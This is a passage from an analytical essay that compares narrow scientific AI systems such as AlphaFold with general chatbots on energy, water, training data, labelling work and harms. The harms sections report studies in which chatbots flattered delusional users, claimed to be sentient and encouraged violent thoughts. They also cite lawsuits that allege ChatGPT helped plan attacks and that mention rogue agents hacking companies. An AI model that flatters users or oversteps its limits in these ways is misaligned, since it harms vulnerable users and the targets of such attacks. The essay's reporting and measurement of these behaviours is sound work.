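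The history supports only part of this objection. Google's researchers developed the *transformer*, the attention-based design behind today's chatbots, mainly for translation, a fairly narrow task. AlphaFold 2 won its competition two years before ChatGPT was released. Narrow systems clearly benefit from research on methods that work across many fields, but this research doesn't require a company to sell a chatbot. Work on narrow systems can also help general ones. Hassabis told Abram that models such as Google's Gemini still need the kind of search that his team developed for AlphaGo, which played only Go.

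A more serious problem for anyone who wants to replace chatbots with science is that the money spent on chatbots might not go to science instead. Most of it comes from investors and companies that hope to make a profit. If chatbots lost their appeal, those investors might choose robots, advertising or property over protein research. The same uncertainty about where money would otherwise go applies to the philanthropists who fund AI safety.

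Chips and skilled people can move between the two kinds of work more easily, and chatbots seem to attract both. Lichtenberg reports that Google merged its two main AI research groups in 2023, partly to pool the computing power it needed for Gemini. Crouse reports that in July 2025 Microsoft hired about two dozen DeepMind employees for a team that builds consumer products. Neither Lichtenberg nor Crouse reports that a scientific project stopped as a result, and Hassabis told Abram that he was still building systems like AlphaFold. But a smaller chatbot industry would probably make it easier for scientists to hire programmers and rent chips.

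Isomorphic's $2.1 billion shows that investors will fund narrow scientific systems when they expect to own a resulting drug. They have much less reason to pay for a free database, or for the decades of laboratory work that produced AlphaFold's training data. Even at $100,000 each, 170,000 protein structures would have cost $17 billion. A government that wants another AlphaFold could start by funding a similar data collection in a field that lacks one, even if chatbot companies don't shrink.

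## Energy, water, data and labour used by each kind of system

Hao's case for narrow systems also depends on the claim that they use few resources. MIT News quotes her as saying of AlphaFold that "there's no need for fast supercomputing because the datasets are small".

People who argue about AI's energy use often confuse the energy needed to train a model, to produce one answer, and to produce all its answers combined. Training a chatbot takes an enormous amount of energy and each answer takes very little, but a billion people use it. AlphaFold took little energy to train, but a single prediction can use more than dozens of chatbot answers.

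Most of the figures below are in watt-hours (Wh) or multiples of them. One watt-hour is enough energy to run a 10-watt light bulb for six minutes. A kilowatt-hour (kWh) is a thousand watt-hours, a megawatt-hour (MWh) a million, a gigawatt-hour (GWh) a billion and a terawatt-hour (TWh) a trillion.

### Training AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2's developers described their hardware and training time in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, but not the energy they used. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, has made a detailed estimate for Grok 4, a general-purpose model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI's assumptions about chips and data centres also give an upper limit for AlphaFold:

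1. Each AlphaFold model trained on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3, a chip designed for AI. Suppose that each core drew 700 watts, the maximum for one of the much newer H100 chips that trained Grok 4.
2. Other computer hardware multiplies this by 2.03, and cooling and power losses multiply it by another 1.2. Each core then accounts for about 1,705 watts, and all 128 for 218 kilowatts.
3. Training took about a week, followed by four days of fine-tuning on longer stretches of protein. Over those 264 hours, one model used 57.6 MWh.
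4. The developers trained an initial model, used its predictions as extra training examples, and then trained five final models. Six models used about 346 MWh.

That is roughly the annual electricity use of 33 American households. The true figure is probably much lower, because two TPU v3 cores share a chip and Google gives the chip's maximum power as 450 watts. Using that number in step 1 lowers the total to about 111 MWh.

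Training Grok 4 took about 246 million H100-hours. Epoch AI assumes that the chips averaged three quarters of their maximum power, which gives 310 GWh, about 900 times the upper limit for AlphaFold and 2,800 times the lower figure. This estimate relies on vague public statements by xAI, so it could be quite wrong. AlgeriaTech reports that Stanford University put the training emissions at 72,816 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about half of Epoch AI's 154,000. An error of that size would hardly affect the comparison, because the energy estimate for Grok 4 is at least hundreds of times that for AlphaFold.

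A correct figure can sound large or small depending on the comparison. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, says that training Grok 4 took as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. That energy, 310 GWh, would also supply a year's electricity for about 29,000 American households. The town is smaller because its total also includes fuel for cars, heating and industry.

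Our World in Data reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimate of training compute, about 940 septillion calculations (a septillion has 24 zeros). Epoch AI estimates about 500 septillion for Grok 4, formerly the largest model. If GPT-6 Astra needed the same energy per calculation as Grok 4, its training took about 580 GWh, though newer chips probably reduced the total.

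All these figures cover only final training runs. Ostrovsky reports that AI companies use many times as much compute on experiments and failed attempts as on the final run, and AlphaFold's developers must have had failures too.

### Whether AlphaFold needed a supercomputer

Hao is right that AlphaFold used a tiny fraction of the computing behind a leading chatbot. Even on the generous assumptions above, its hardware drew about 0.2 megawatts, while the largest training runs now draw more than 100 megawatts, according to Epoch AI.

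However, AlphaFold needed fast hardware. Training one of its models on a single core would have taken almost four years. Few biology departments owned a cluster of 128 such cores in 2020, though a well-funded one could have rented it. OpenFold's developers, who made the near-copy with public code, later found that accuracy rose quickly early in training, so scientists can train a useful version with much less computing than a full run. Once the model is trained, a single graphics chip is enough to predict the structures of most proteins.

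Her claim that the datasets are small is only half true. The roughly 170,000 known structures are a small dataset, but one of the sequence databases that AlphaFold searches, which its developers helped to build, covers about 2.2 billion sequences. When the developers removed that database and another large one, average accuracy fell by 6.1 points on a 100-point scale. They also had the initial model predict structures for about 350,000 more sequences, and three quarters of the final models' training examples came from those predictions. This large supply of sequences, which are cheaper to obtain than structures, is part of the reason AlphaFold could manage with so few known structures.

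### The range among narrow systems

Other narrow systems also take far less energy to train than a leading general-purpose model. Lam and colleagues trained GraphCast, the weather model, on 32 of Google's TPU v4 chips for about four weeks. Hayes and colleagues used about 1.07 septillion calculations to train ESM3, the large protein model.

| System | How the estimate works | Training energy |
|---|---|---|
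| GraphCast | Hardware and time, with the generous assumptions used for AlphaFold | at most 37 MWh |
| AlphaFold 2, six models | Hardware and time | at most 346 MWh, more likely about 111 |
| ESM3 | Number of calculations, at Grok 4's energy per calculation | about 660 MWh |
| Grok 4 | Chip-hours | 310,000 MWh |

ESM3 is far larger than AlphaFold 2, but training it may have taken only two to six times as much energy, partly because newer chips do more calculations per watt-hour. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to energy use. A model with a narrow purpose isn't necessarily cheap to train either. Biology models are small compared with Grok 4 mostly because nobody has yet spent as much on training one. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 cost $490 million to train.

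Some narrow systems save energy. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts says its AI model uses about 1,000 times less energy per forecast than its conventional model. But the centre still has to run the conventional model, which provides the AI model's starting point.

### The energy for one answer

AlphaFold loses its energy advantage over chatbots when the two are compared per answer. For an ordinary protein of 384 amino acids, each of AlphaFold's five final models takes 1.1 minutes on a V100, an older graphics chip that draws at most 250 watts. Running all five uses up to 23 Wh. For a protein of 2,500 amino acids, the total is about 2.6 kWh. Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 Wh to answer a 100-word message, including a share of the energy for developing the model. The 384-amino-acid protein therefore takes up to about as much energy as 38 chatbot answers.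 The prediction is still worthwhile for a biologist who would otherwise spend months on an experiment, and looking up an existing prediction in the public database uses almost no energy.

Other estimates for chatbots are lower. *Your Laptop Is the Least Efficient AI Data Centre* (Adolf, 2026) lists OpenAI chief Sam Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query, Google's figure of 0.24 Wh for a median Gemini text prompt, and an independent estimate of 0.3 Wh for GPT-4o. Outsiders can't easily check the two company figures, and a median doesn't show how much energy the hardest prompts use.

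Hard prompts can be much more expensive. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, measured 46 models on seven kinds of task. An answer in ordinary conversation took 184 joules on average, or 0.05 Wh. When models worked through a problem step by step, an answer took 4,625 joules, or 1.3 Wh, which is 25 times as much. There are two reasons for this:

- Reasoning models write about ten times as much text.
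- Each word also takes more energy. A model has to keep a record of what it has written in the chip's memory, so long answers fill the memory and the chip can serve fewer people at once.

The same model can be at either end of the range of energy use, depending on the task. Qwen 3 32B, a Chinese model, used 95 joules per answer in conversation and 2,192 when it reasoned through problems. These measurements cover only the graphics chips, which account for 50–70% of a data centre's energy, so the total energy use is up to twice as high.

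In *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, Yang and Armour (October 2026) measured how much energy 86 models that anyone can download used per correct answer. On AIME, a mathematics competition for American school pupils, the models that got at least 80% right used between 1.5 and 50 Wh per correct answer, counting only the chips. Switching on reasoning multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average and typically raised scores by 4.5 points out of 100. The score fell in 8 of 44 comparisons, often because the model ran out of space before finishing.

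Yang and Armour also found that the extra energy a model uses often brings users no benefit. One model with reasoning switched on used 27 times as much energy as another model without reasoning and scored slightly lower. Users can therefore save a lot of energy by choosing carefully among general-purpose models.

| Result | Energy | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in conversation | 0.05 Wh | Chips only |
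| Free chatbot answer | 0.6 Wh | Data centre and a share of development |
| Answer to a problem, with reasoning | 1.3 Wh | Chips only |
| Correct competition answer, good models | 1.5–50 Wh | Chips only |
| AlphaFold 2 structure, 384 amino acids | up to 23 Wh | Chips only |
| Short AI-generated video | 7–322 Wh | Chips only |

### When a small model can do the same job

Energy comparisons are more useful between systems that can do the same task. Comparing AlphaFold with a chatbot reveals little about waste, because neither can do the other's job. *Power Hungry Processing* (Luccioni and colleagues, 2024), the origin of the common claim that task-specific models use far less energy, compared 88 models on ten tasks. It found that large multi-purpose models used orders of magnitude more energy than smaller specialised ones, especially for generating text and images.

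Low energy use is only an advantage if the small model does the job well enough, so *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference* (Zschache and Hartwig, 2025) also measured accuracy. In the main test, the researchers, from the German Environment Agency, had models sort 378 public comments about where Germany should store its nuclear waste into 14 topics. The small models were trained on half of the comments, while the large language models received only instructions and a list of topics. The most accurate model was a small one, and it used much less energy than any of the large language models.

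The result changed on four popular datasets of news, reviews and short messages. On each one, at least one language model beat the best small model. Of 200 news articles, the best language model sorted 88% correctly and the best small model 83%, a difference of ten articles. The language model used 34.15 Wh, about 16,000 times as much energy as the small model's 0.0021 Wh.

Although the ratio is large, the language model used only 0.17 Wh per article, which an organisation might accept in exchange for fewer mistakes. Zschache and Hartwig add that the language models may have seen these popular datasets during training, which would make the models look more accurate than they are. But examples in the instructions might have made the language models more accurate on the German comments. The study strongly supports the claim that small models save energy, but whether they are equally accurate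 depends on the task.

In *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2025) reject the assumptions that AI improves mainly because models get bigger and that every interesting problem needs a big model. They show that on many benchmarks, results improve with model size and then level off. A model of about one gigabyte can outline organs in medical scans well. For tables of business data, methods that build decision trees are faster and more accurate than neural networks. In one study of epilepsy patients, a simple statistical model predicted the outcome of treatment as well as deep learning did.

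They also think the race for scale is unsustainable because demand for computing grows faster than performance. In 2013 a researcher could train a leading model in a day on a games console, but by 2020 training took more computing than the largest supercomputer could supply in a day. Few universities can afford that, so power over AI moves to a handful of companies. Newer figures from Our World in Data fit this part of the argument, showing that training compute for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010 and that the seven models trained with the most compute all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google.

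The evidence on whether scaling up still improves AI models is mixed. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that Grok 4 learned from more data than any earlier model, but reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. That supports the view that good methods matter as much as size. The mathematical results of 2026 count against the broader case for small systems, since they came from large general-purpose models and no small system has matched them. Varoquaux and colleagues don't deny that scale is sometimes useful. Their evidence is strongest for well-defined tasks such as reading scans and sorting records, and many organisations now use a chatbot for such tasks.

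### Adding up all the answers

A researcher can estimate the energy of ordinary ChatGPT conversations from the number of messages. Chatterji and colleagues found in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) that about 700 million weekly users sent 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or about 26 each. By June 2026 ChatGPT had roughly one billion weekly users. If they write as often as before and each answer takes 0.6 Wh, a year's use comes to

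1,000,000,000 × 26 × 52 × 0.6 Wh ≈ 811 GWh

or about 0.8 TWh. That is more than twice the energy for training Grok 4, so use can easily overtake training. The result also depends heavily on the difficulty of the questions. If one message in ten took 10 Wh, the total would rise to about 2.1 TWh.

By the same method, predicting 200 million protein structures at 23 Wh each would take 4.6 GWh, or 0.9 GWh with one model instead of five. Creating the AlphaFold database therefore probably took more energy than training AlphaFold did. Use of ChatGPT consumes 4.6 GWh in about two days.

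The International Energy Agency estimates that the world's data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024 and expects the total to more than double by 2030 (cited in Yang and Armour). A year of ordinary ChatGPT conversations uses 0.8 TWh, about 0.2% of the 2024 figure. Data centres also store photographs, stream films and process payments, so AI accounts for only part of the total.

AI's share is growing fast. Ostrovsky estimates AI's worldwide power use in mid-2026 at tens of gigawatts. Even a constant ten gigawatts would use 88 TWh a year, more than 100 times the estimate for ChatGPT conversations. The rest goes to training, experiments, agents, video, other companies' chatbots, and systems that most people never think of as AI, such as those that choose advertisements. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five leading developers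 together probably used less than half.

An American household would have to send a chatbot more than 400 messages a day to add 1% to its electricity use, so it is misleading to tell people that they are harming the climate by chatting. AI's total energy use still matters. AI takes only a few percent of American electricity, less than lighting or air conditioning, but the power that data centres need has been doubling roughly every year. If that continues, American AI data centres could need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade, nearly as much as all of the country's industry used on average in 2025.

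The totals are uncertain. Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, explains that the International Energy Agency extended an American method that counts the equipment companies buy and makes assumptions about how heavily they use it. On 27 November 2026 the US Energy Information Administration proposed a yearly survey of every data centre of at least one megawatt, according to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026). The survey may provide better data, but it would not show how much of the data centres' electricity went to chatbots.

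### Water

Data centres use water for cooling, and many power stations use it too. Epoch AI assumes 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour at the data centre and about 0.6 litres for generating electricity from natural gas. At the combined 2.4 litres per kilowatt-hour, training Grok 4 took about 750 million litres, or 300 Olympic swimming pools. The upper limit for AlphaFold 2 is about 830,000 litres, a third of one pool.

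A chatbot answer that takes 0.6 Wh of electricity uses about 1.4 millilitres of water, less than a third of a teaspoon. A year of ChatGPT conversations would use almost two billion litres. According to a summary by the programmer Simon Willison, the French developer Mistral reported that training its Large 2 model and running it for 18 months consumed 281 million litres of water and emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

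A global total matters less for water than for carbon. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it is emitted, but using two billion litres of water might be trivial in a wet region and ruinous for a dry town that had to supply it all. Journalists therefore often compare a data centre's water use with that of the people who live nearby.

In *Empire of AI*, Hao wrote that a data centre Google planned in Cerrillos, near Santiago in Chile, could use more than 1,000 times as much water as the area's roughly 88,000 residents. In late 2025 the blogger Andy Masley pointed out that this was implausible. Hao acknowledged the mistake, which came from confusing litres with cubic metres and made the figure 1,000 times too high. The data centre would actually have used about as much water as the residents. That would still be a lot for one site in a region short of water, so her concern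 about the project was reasonable. The mistake doesn't affect her comparison between AlphaFold and chatbots.

### Where the training data came from

AlphaFold was trained on the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive that has collected protein structures since 1971. Specialists check each structure before adding it. Most scientific journals require biologists to deposit their structures in the archive, so the people who produced the data knew that others would reuse it.

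Developers of general-purpose models collect far more data and know much less about it. Ostrovsky describes the training text as a significant share of everything written on the internet. Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on about 36 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most of the people who wrote the text didn't know that a company would use it to train a model, and some have sued. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over roughly 500,000 books that it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

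AlphaFold learned from protein structures worth roughly $17 billion, whereas the electricity for training it cost at most about $35,000 at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Taxpayers and charities had already paid for almost all of the structures, so Google DeepMind didn't have to. Hao's example therefore shows that a small model can be enough once society has spent decades producing excellent data. Most fields don't have such an archive, and building one could cost much more than training a chatbot.

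General-purpose models also rely on work that people did for other reasons. Most authors never agreed to have their work reused, unlike the biologists who gave their molecular structures to an archive meant for reuse. A developer could remove much of this difference by paying for licences, without making its model smaller.

### The people who label the data

Chatbots also need new human work. People label harmful text for filters, write sample answers and compare a model's replies. The best-known account of this work is Billy Perrigo's investigation for *Time* in January 2023. OpenAI had hired the outsourcing company Sama, whose workers in Kenya read and labelled descriptions of child sexual abuse, murder, suicide and torture. They took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, although OpenAI had agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour for the work. One man told Perrigo that he had recurring visions after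 reading a graphic passage. Sama ended the work eight months early.

That account describes a few dozen people at one company in 2021 and 2022, so it can't show what data workers typically earn today. Some now earn much more because, as models improved, developers began to hire doctors, lawyers and programmers to write and check difficult examples. Mercor, which recruits them, said in October 2025 that it paid an average of more than $85 an hour. Other workers still read violent material for a few dollars.

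How much labelling a system needs depends mainly on whether correct answers already exist. AlphaFold needed no labelling workers because the archive already contained the correct structures. GraphCast didn't either, because its forecasts could be checked against the weather that followed. Other narrow systems do, such as a program that finds tumours, which needs doctors to mark them on thousands of scans. About 49,000 people, hired through an online marketplace for small tasks, labelled ImageNet, the collection of photographs used to train many image-recognition systems.

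Low pay is also avoidable, even at scale, because a company that can afford to train a leading model can afford to pay several times as much to the people who make it safe to use. The three contracts that Perrigo describes were worth about $200,000 in total, or 0.04% of Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of training Grok 4.

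## Harms caused by each kind of system

The Kenyan workers who read violent text to help build OpenAI's filters could say what had disturbed them. It is much harder to tell whether a chatbot harmed a user, because the user may have been lonely, ill or suicidal before the first conversation.

Claims about AI harms vary widely in strength. An *allegation* is an accusation that no court or researcher has tested yet. An *association* is a pattern, for example that people who spend more time with chatbots tend to feel worse. A system is an *established cause* of harm when there is good reason to think the harm would have been milder, or would not have happened, without it. Most of the evidence that chatbots harm their users consists of allegations and associations. The clearest cases of established harm come from narrow systems that make decisions about people.

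### What eight states allege

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it. They allege that ChatGPT then reinforces users' delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps people plan violent attacks, including mass shootings (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from sharing personal matters with their parents or friends (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026).

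The suits also cover catastrophic risk. The states accuse OpenAI of creating the rogue agents that hacked other companies, and Idaho's complaint mentions "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". Some of the states want courts to restrict work on self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models share human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

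OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", such as parental controls and break reminders, and that no system can be perfect. It had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, and Fortune notes that all the allegations may concern events before then. The states doubt that the current version is any less dangerous. Common Sense Media tested the teenage version and said some of its protections don't work as intended.

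A victory for the states would not necessarily show that ChatGPT hurt anyone. Their consumer protection claims mainly concern whether OpenAI misled its customers, so a court could find that the company exaggerated ChatGPT's safety without deciding what caused a particular death. Private plaintiffs usually have to prove more. Fortune (2025) reports that seven suits from November 2025, on behalf of six adults and one teenager, allege wrongful death, assisted suicide and negligence.

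The most useful evidence from the lawsuits may be documents. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, which announced the first state suit in June, accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. If such warnings exist, they would show what OpenAI knew, but neither they nor the number of lawsuits would show how many users were harmed.

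### More than a million users in distress

The best-known figures on troubled users come from OpenAI itself. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of users who show certain signs in a given week. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. The last column applies the same shares to a billion users, although the shares may have changed since.

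| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Of 800 million | Of 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 700,000 |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,200,000 | 1,500,000 |
| Possible unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,200,000 | 1,500,000 |

The rows overlap because one person can show several signs. The estimates come from software that looks for rare events, so even a low rate of false alarms can inflate them. If the software wrongly flagged 1 in 2,000 healthy users for psychosis, those errors alone would account for about 0.05% of users, most of the estimated 0.07%. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody outside OpenAI has verified the figures. Steven Adler, who used to lead safety projects at OpenAI, has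 warned that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that makes them look good, according to an article from Santa Clara University.

Even if the figures are accurate, they don't show that ChatGPT caused any of this distress. Some people in any large group are suicidal, so we need to know whether ChatGPT's users are more suicidal than similar people who don't use it. In a 2023 US government survey, about 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the previous year. If each spent only one week planning, about 0.03% of adults would be planning in any given week. If they averaged five or six weeks, the weekly share would be 0.15%, the same as OpenAI's figure.

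ChatGPT's users may therefore be no more suicidal than other people, or they may be much more so, because many people who are planning suicide won't mention it to a chatbot. The figure for psychosis is just as hard to interpret. A 2018 review of surveys found that about 0.4% of people have a psychotic disorder at any one time, which is almost six times OpenAI's 0.07%, but having a disorder is different from showing signs of it in a week's messages.

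The weekly share could be 0.15% whether a chatbot attracts people who are already in distress, makes them worse, or helps them. To find out which is happening, researchers would have to follow similar people with and without chatbots, or decide at random who gets access.

Suicides among chatbot users don't by themselves show that chatbots cause suicide. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. At that rate, roughly 90,000 of a billion chatbot users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect, and many of them would leave conversations behind. If chatbots raised or lowered the number of suicides by 1%, there would be about 900 more or fewer deaths a year. Lawsuits can't show which is happening, because the deaths that chatbots help prevent don't lead to lawsuits. But the conversations can still show that a chatbot behaved terribly in a particular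 case, for example by encouraging someone to kill themselves.

### Delusions

Psychiatrists have started to search their own records for cases of psychosis linked to chatbots. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the notes of 215,712 patients who received mental health care at an American medical centre between December 2022 and April 2026. They found 28 people (0.013%) whose chatbot use had apparently made their psychosis worse.

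The chatbot seemed to have amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases and to have brought on symptoms in previously healthy people in only three. Seventeen of the patients were having their first psychotic episode, so people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. But a first episode would often have happened anyway at their age (the median was 27.5), and Bergson and colleagues say their design can't establish causation.

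The true number of cases could be much higher than 28, because the search could find a case only if the patient mentioned the chatbot and a clinician wrote it down. The researchers think their figure of 0.013% converges with OpenAI's estimates, one of which is that 0.01% of messages show possible psychosis or mania. But the researchers' figure is a share of patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's is a share of messages, so the similarity is probably a coincidence.

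A patient's drug use, illness and chatbot can also contribute to the same psychotic episode. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice. The paper attributes the episode itself to drugs.

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from chatbot conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement), and in 21.2% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. The chatbots encouraged violent thoughts in a third of the cases where users disclosed them. This is strong evidence that chatbots behaved badly in these conversations. But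 the study had no comparison group of heavy users who stayed well, so it can't show how often this behaviour leads to delusions.

Some newer models do better. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took 589 stretches of real conversation from 18 such users and had other models write the next reply. GPT-5.4 showed behaviour linked to delusions, such as endorsing a false belief, in 15.6% of its replies, compared with 86.2% in the original conversations.

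About half of that difference arises because the researchers picked conversations in which a chatbot had behaved badly. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, but when the researchers gave it the same conversations again, its rate was only 50.3%. The fairer comparison is therefore between 50.3% and 15.6%, which is still a large improvement. Newer models aren't always better, though, as GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, whose rate was 32.3%. Long conversations also remain a weakness. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm in a suicidal user rose from 30.0% to 41.1%.

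### Dependence

Far more people use chatbots for company than develop delusions, but the effects are less dramatic. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who were heavily involved with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with others reported lower wellbeing.

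Heavy use at the start did not directly predict lower wellbeing a year later, though. It predicted heavy use at the second survey, which was associated with lower wellbeing at that time. This indirect link was tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. Zhang and colleagues suggest that chatbots displace human company, but people who have lost friends might also turn to chatbots. The survey measured chatbot use and human company at the same time, so it can't show which came first. Almost two thirds of the participants dropped out, and chatbot use may have affected them differently.

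Randomised trials are better than observational studies at identifying causes. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports trials that varied how strongly an AI system tried to form a relationship with its users. A moderate setting produced the most attachment and the most demand for future companionship, while a very high setting put people off. Conversations briefly improved people's moods, but this effect faded over the weeks, and the trials found no benefit to psychological or social health. A company can therefore cause attachment by changing how its model behaves, and users may want more of a product that gives them no lasting benefit.

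Some chatbots seem to help people with mental health problems. In an American trial of a chatbot designed for therapy, people with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more than people on a waiting list. But a specialised service that researchers supervise is safer than a general chatbot that a suicidal teenager uses alone, so the trial is better evidence of chatbots' potential than of their usual effects.

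### Medical advice

*CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a 2026 poll in which 32% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Many were trying to decide whether to see a doctor, which is when a mistake can be most dangerous.

Chatbots contain a lot of medical knowledge, but members of the public often fail to benefit from it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people to work out what was wrong in a described case. On their own, the models identified the right condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. A control group, who used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine, did better, at about 47%. Because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, the chatbots probably made people worse at this task.

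The models did so much better on their own partly because medical tests usually give them a complete, well-organised description of the case. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that such tests don't include interviewing a patient, who may leave out the most important symptom.

*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) examined ChatGPT histories shared by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The histories included 15,555 conversations about health. An AI judge rated about one in five of these as high-risk, for reasons such as unsafe doses or missing warnings. When the judge's input also included what each user had told ChatGPT earlier, the share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. For example, a fast may be harmless for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone who has mentioned an ulcer.

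These ratings measure risk rather than actual harm, since nobody knows how many users followed the advice or what they would have done without it. Someone who can't afford a doctor might otherwise have relied on a worse source. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also found that the share of high-risk conversations rose with each newer model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. But they scored each conversation by its worst message, so longer conversations were more likely to be rated high-risk. If people talk for longer with newer models, that could explain part of the increase.

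Tests of emergencies are more worrying. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* found that ChatGPT Health, a feature OpenAI launched in January 2026, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergency cases. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite this result. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three models on questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three made major safety errors. These tests establish faults in the advice, but nobody has yet shown how many patients those faults have injured.

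### When narrow scientific systems are wrong

A wrong prediction from AlphaFold can waste a biologist's time, but there is no well-known case of one injuring a patient. Before a predicted protein leads to a medicine, biologists test the prediction, chemists test the drug, and researchers test it on volunteers in trials. By contrast, a user may act on a chatbot's answer within a minute.

False discoveries can still mislead other researchers. In 2023 a team in Berkeley, California, reported that its A-Lab, a robotic laboratory guided by AI, had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Chemists who re-examined the data in 2024 concluded that none of the materials was new. Software had analysed many of the X-ray measurements incorrectly, and some of the substances were already known. The mistake wasted time and damaged credibility. Other scientists could find it because the team had published its data.

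Narrow medical systems are more dangerous because their output can affect a patient the same day. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program from the company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, Wong and colleagues tested it on the records of more than 27,000 patients at the University of Michigan. The program missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, yet it raised an alert for 18% of all hospitalized patients. Epic disputed the analysis. The study measured the quality of the warnings and did not count deaths.

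A system can also cause harm by doing the wrong task well. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues studied a program that helped American health systems choose patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient would cost, which its developers treated as a measure of how ill the patient was. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program gave Black patients lower scores. Correcting this would have raised Black patients' share of those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The program predicted costs well, so testing the accuracy of those predictions would not have revealed the problem.

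### Dual use in biology and chemistry

Some narrow systems are dangerous because of what they do well. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* describes a 2022 experiment in which Urbina and colleagues showed that a system for designing medicines could also suggest thousands of possible chemical weapons, some of them predicted to be deadlier than known ones. The result shows that knowledge about avoiding poisons can also help someone look for them. The researchers intended the experiment as a warning and made none of the substances, so it does not show that the suggested molecules would work or that an amateur could make one.

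Similar concerns apply to systems that design proteins or genetic sequences. Several safeguards exist, but each has gaps:

- *Limits on access.* Google DeepMind gives the weights of AlphaFold 3 only to academic researchers who apply for them. The weights of AlphaFold 2 are already public.
- *Gaps in the training data.* The developers of the biology models ESM3 and Evo 2 left dangerous viruses out of the data for their public versions. This makes the models less useful to an attacker, but also to a scientist working on a vaccine.
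- *Screening of DNA orders.* Many companies that make DNA check both the order and the customer. In 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers found that some AI-designed versions of harmful proteins could get past the screening software. They helped the suppliers to fix it before publishing, and the new software caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work.
- *Promises by researchers.* In 2024 more than 90 scientists who work on protein design pledged to buy DNA only from companies that screen orders.

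Screening is probably the most useful of these, because it applies whichever model produced the design, and a design can't infect anyone until somebody makes it. But many countries don't require screening, so a customer can look for a supplier that doesn't screen. Safeguards in the models themselves are rare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any.

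### Narrow systems that judge people

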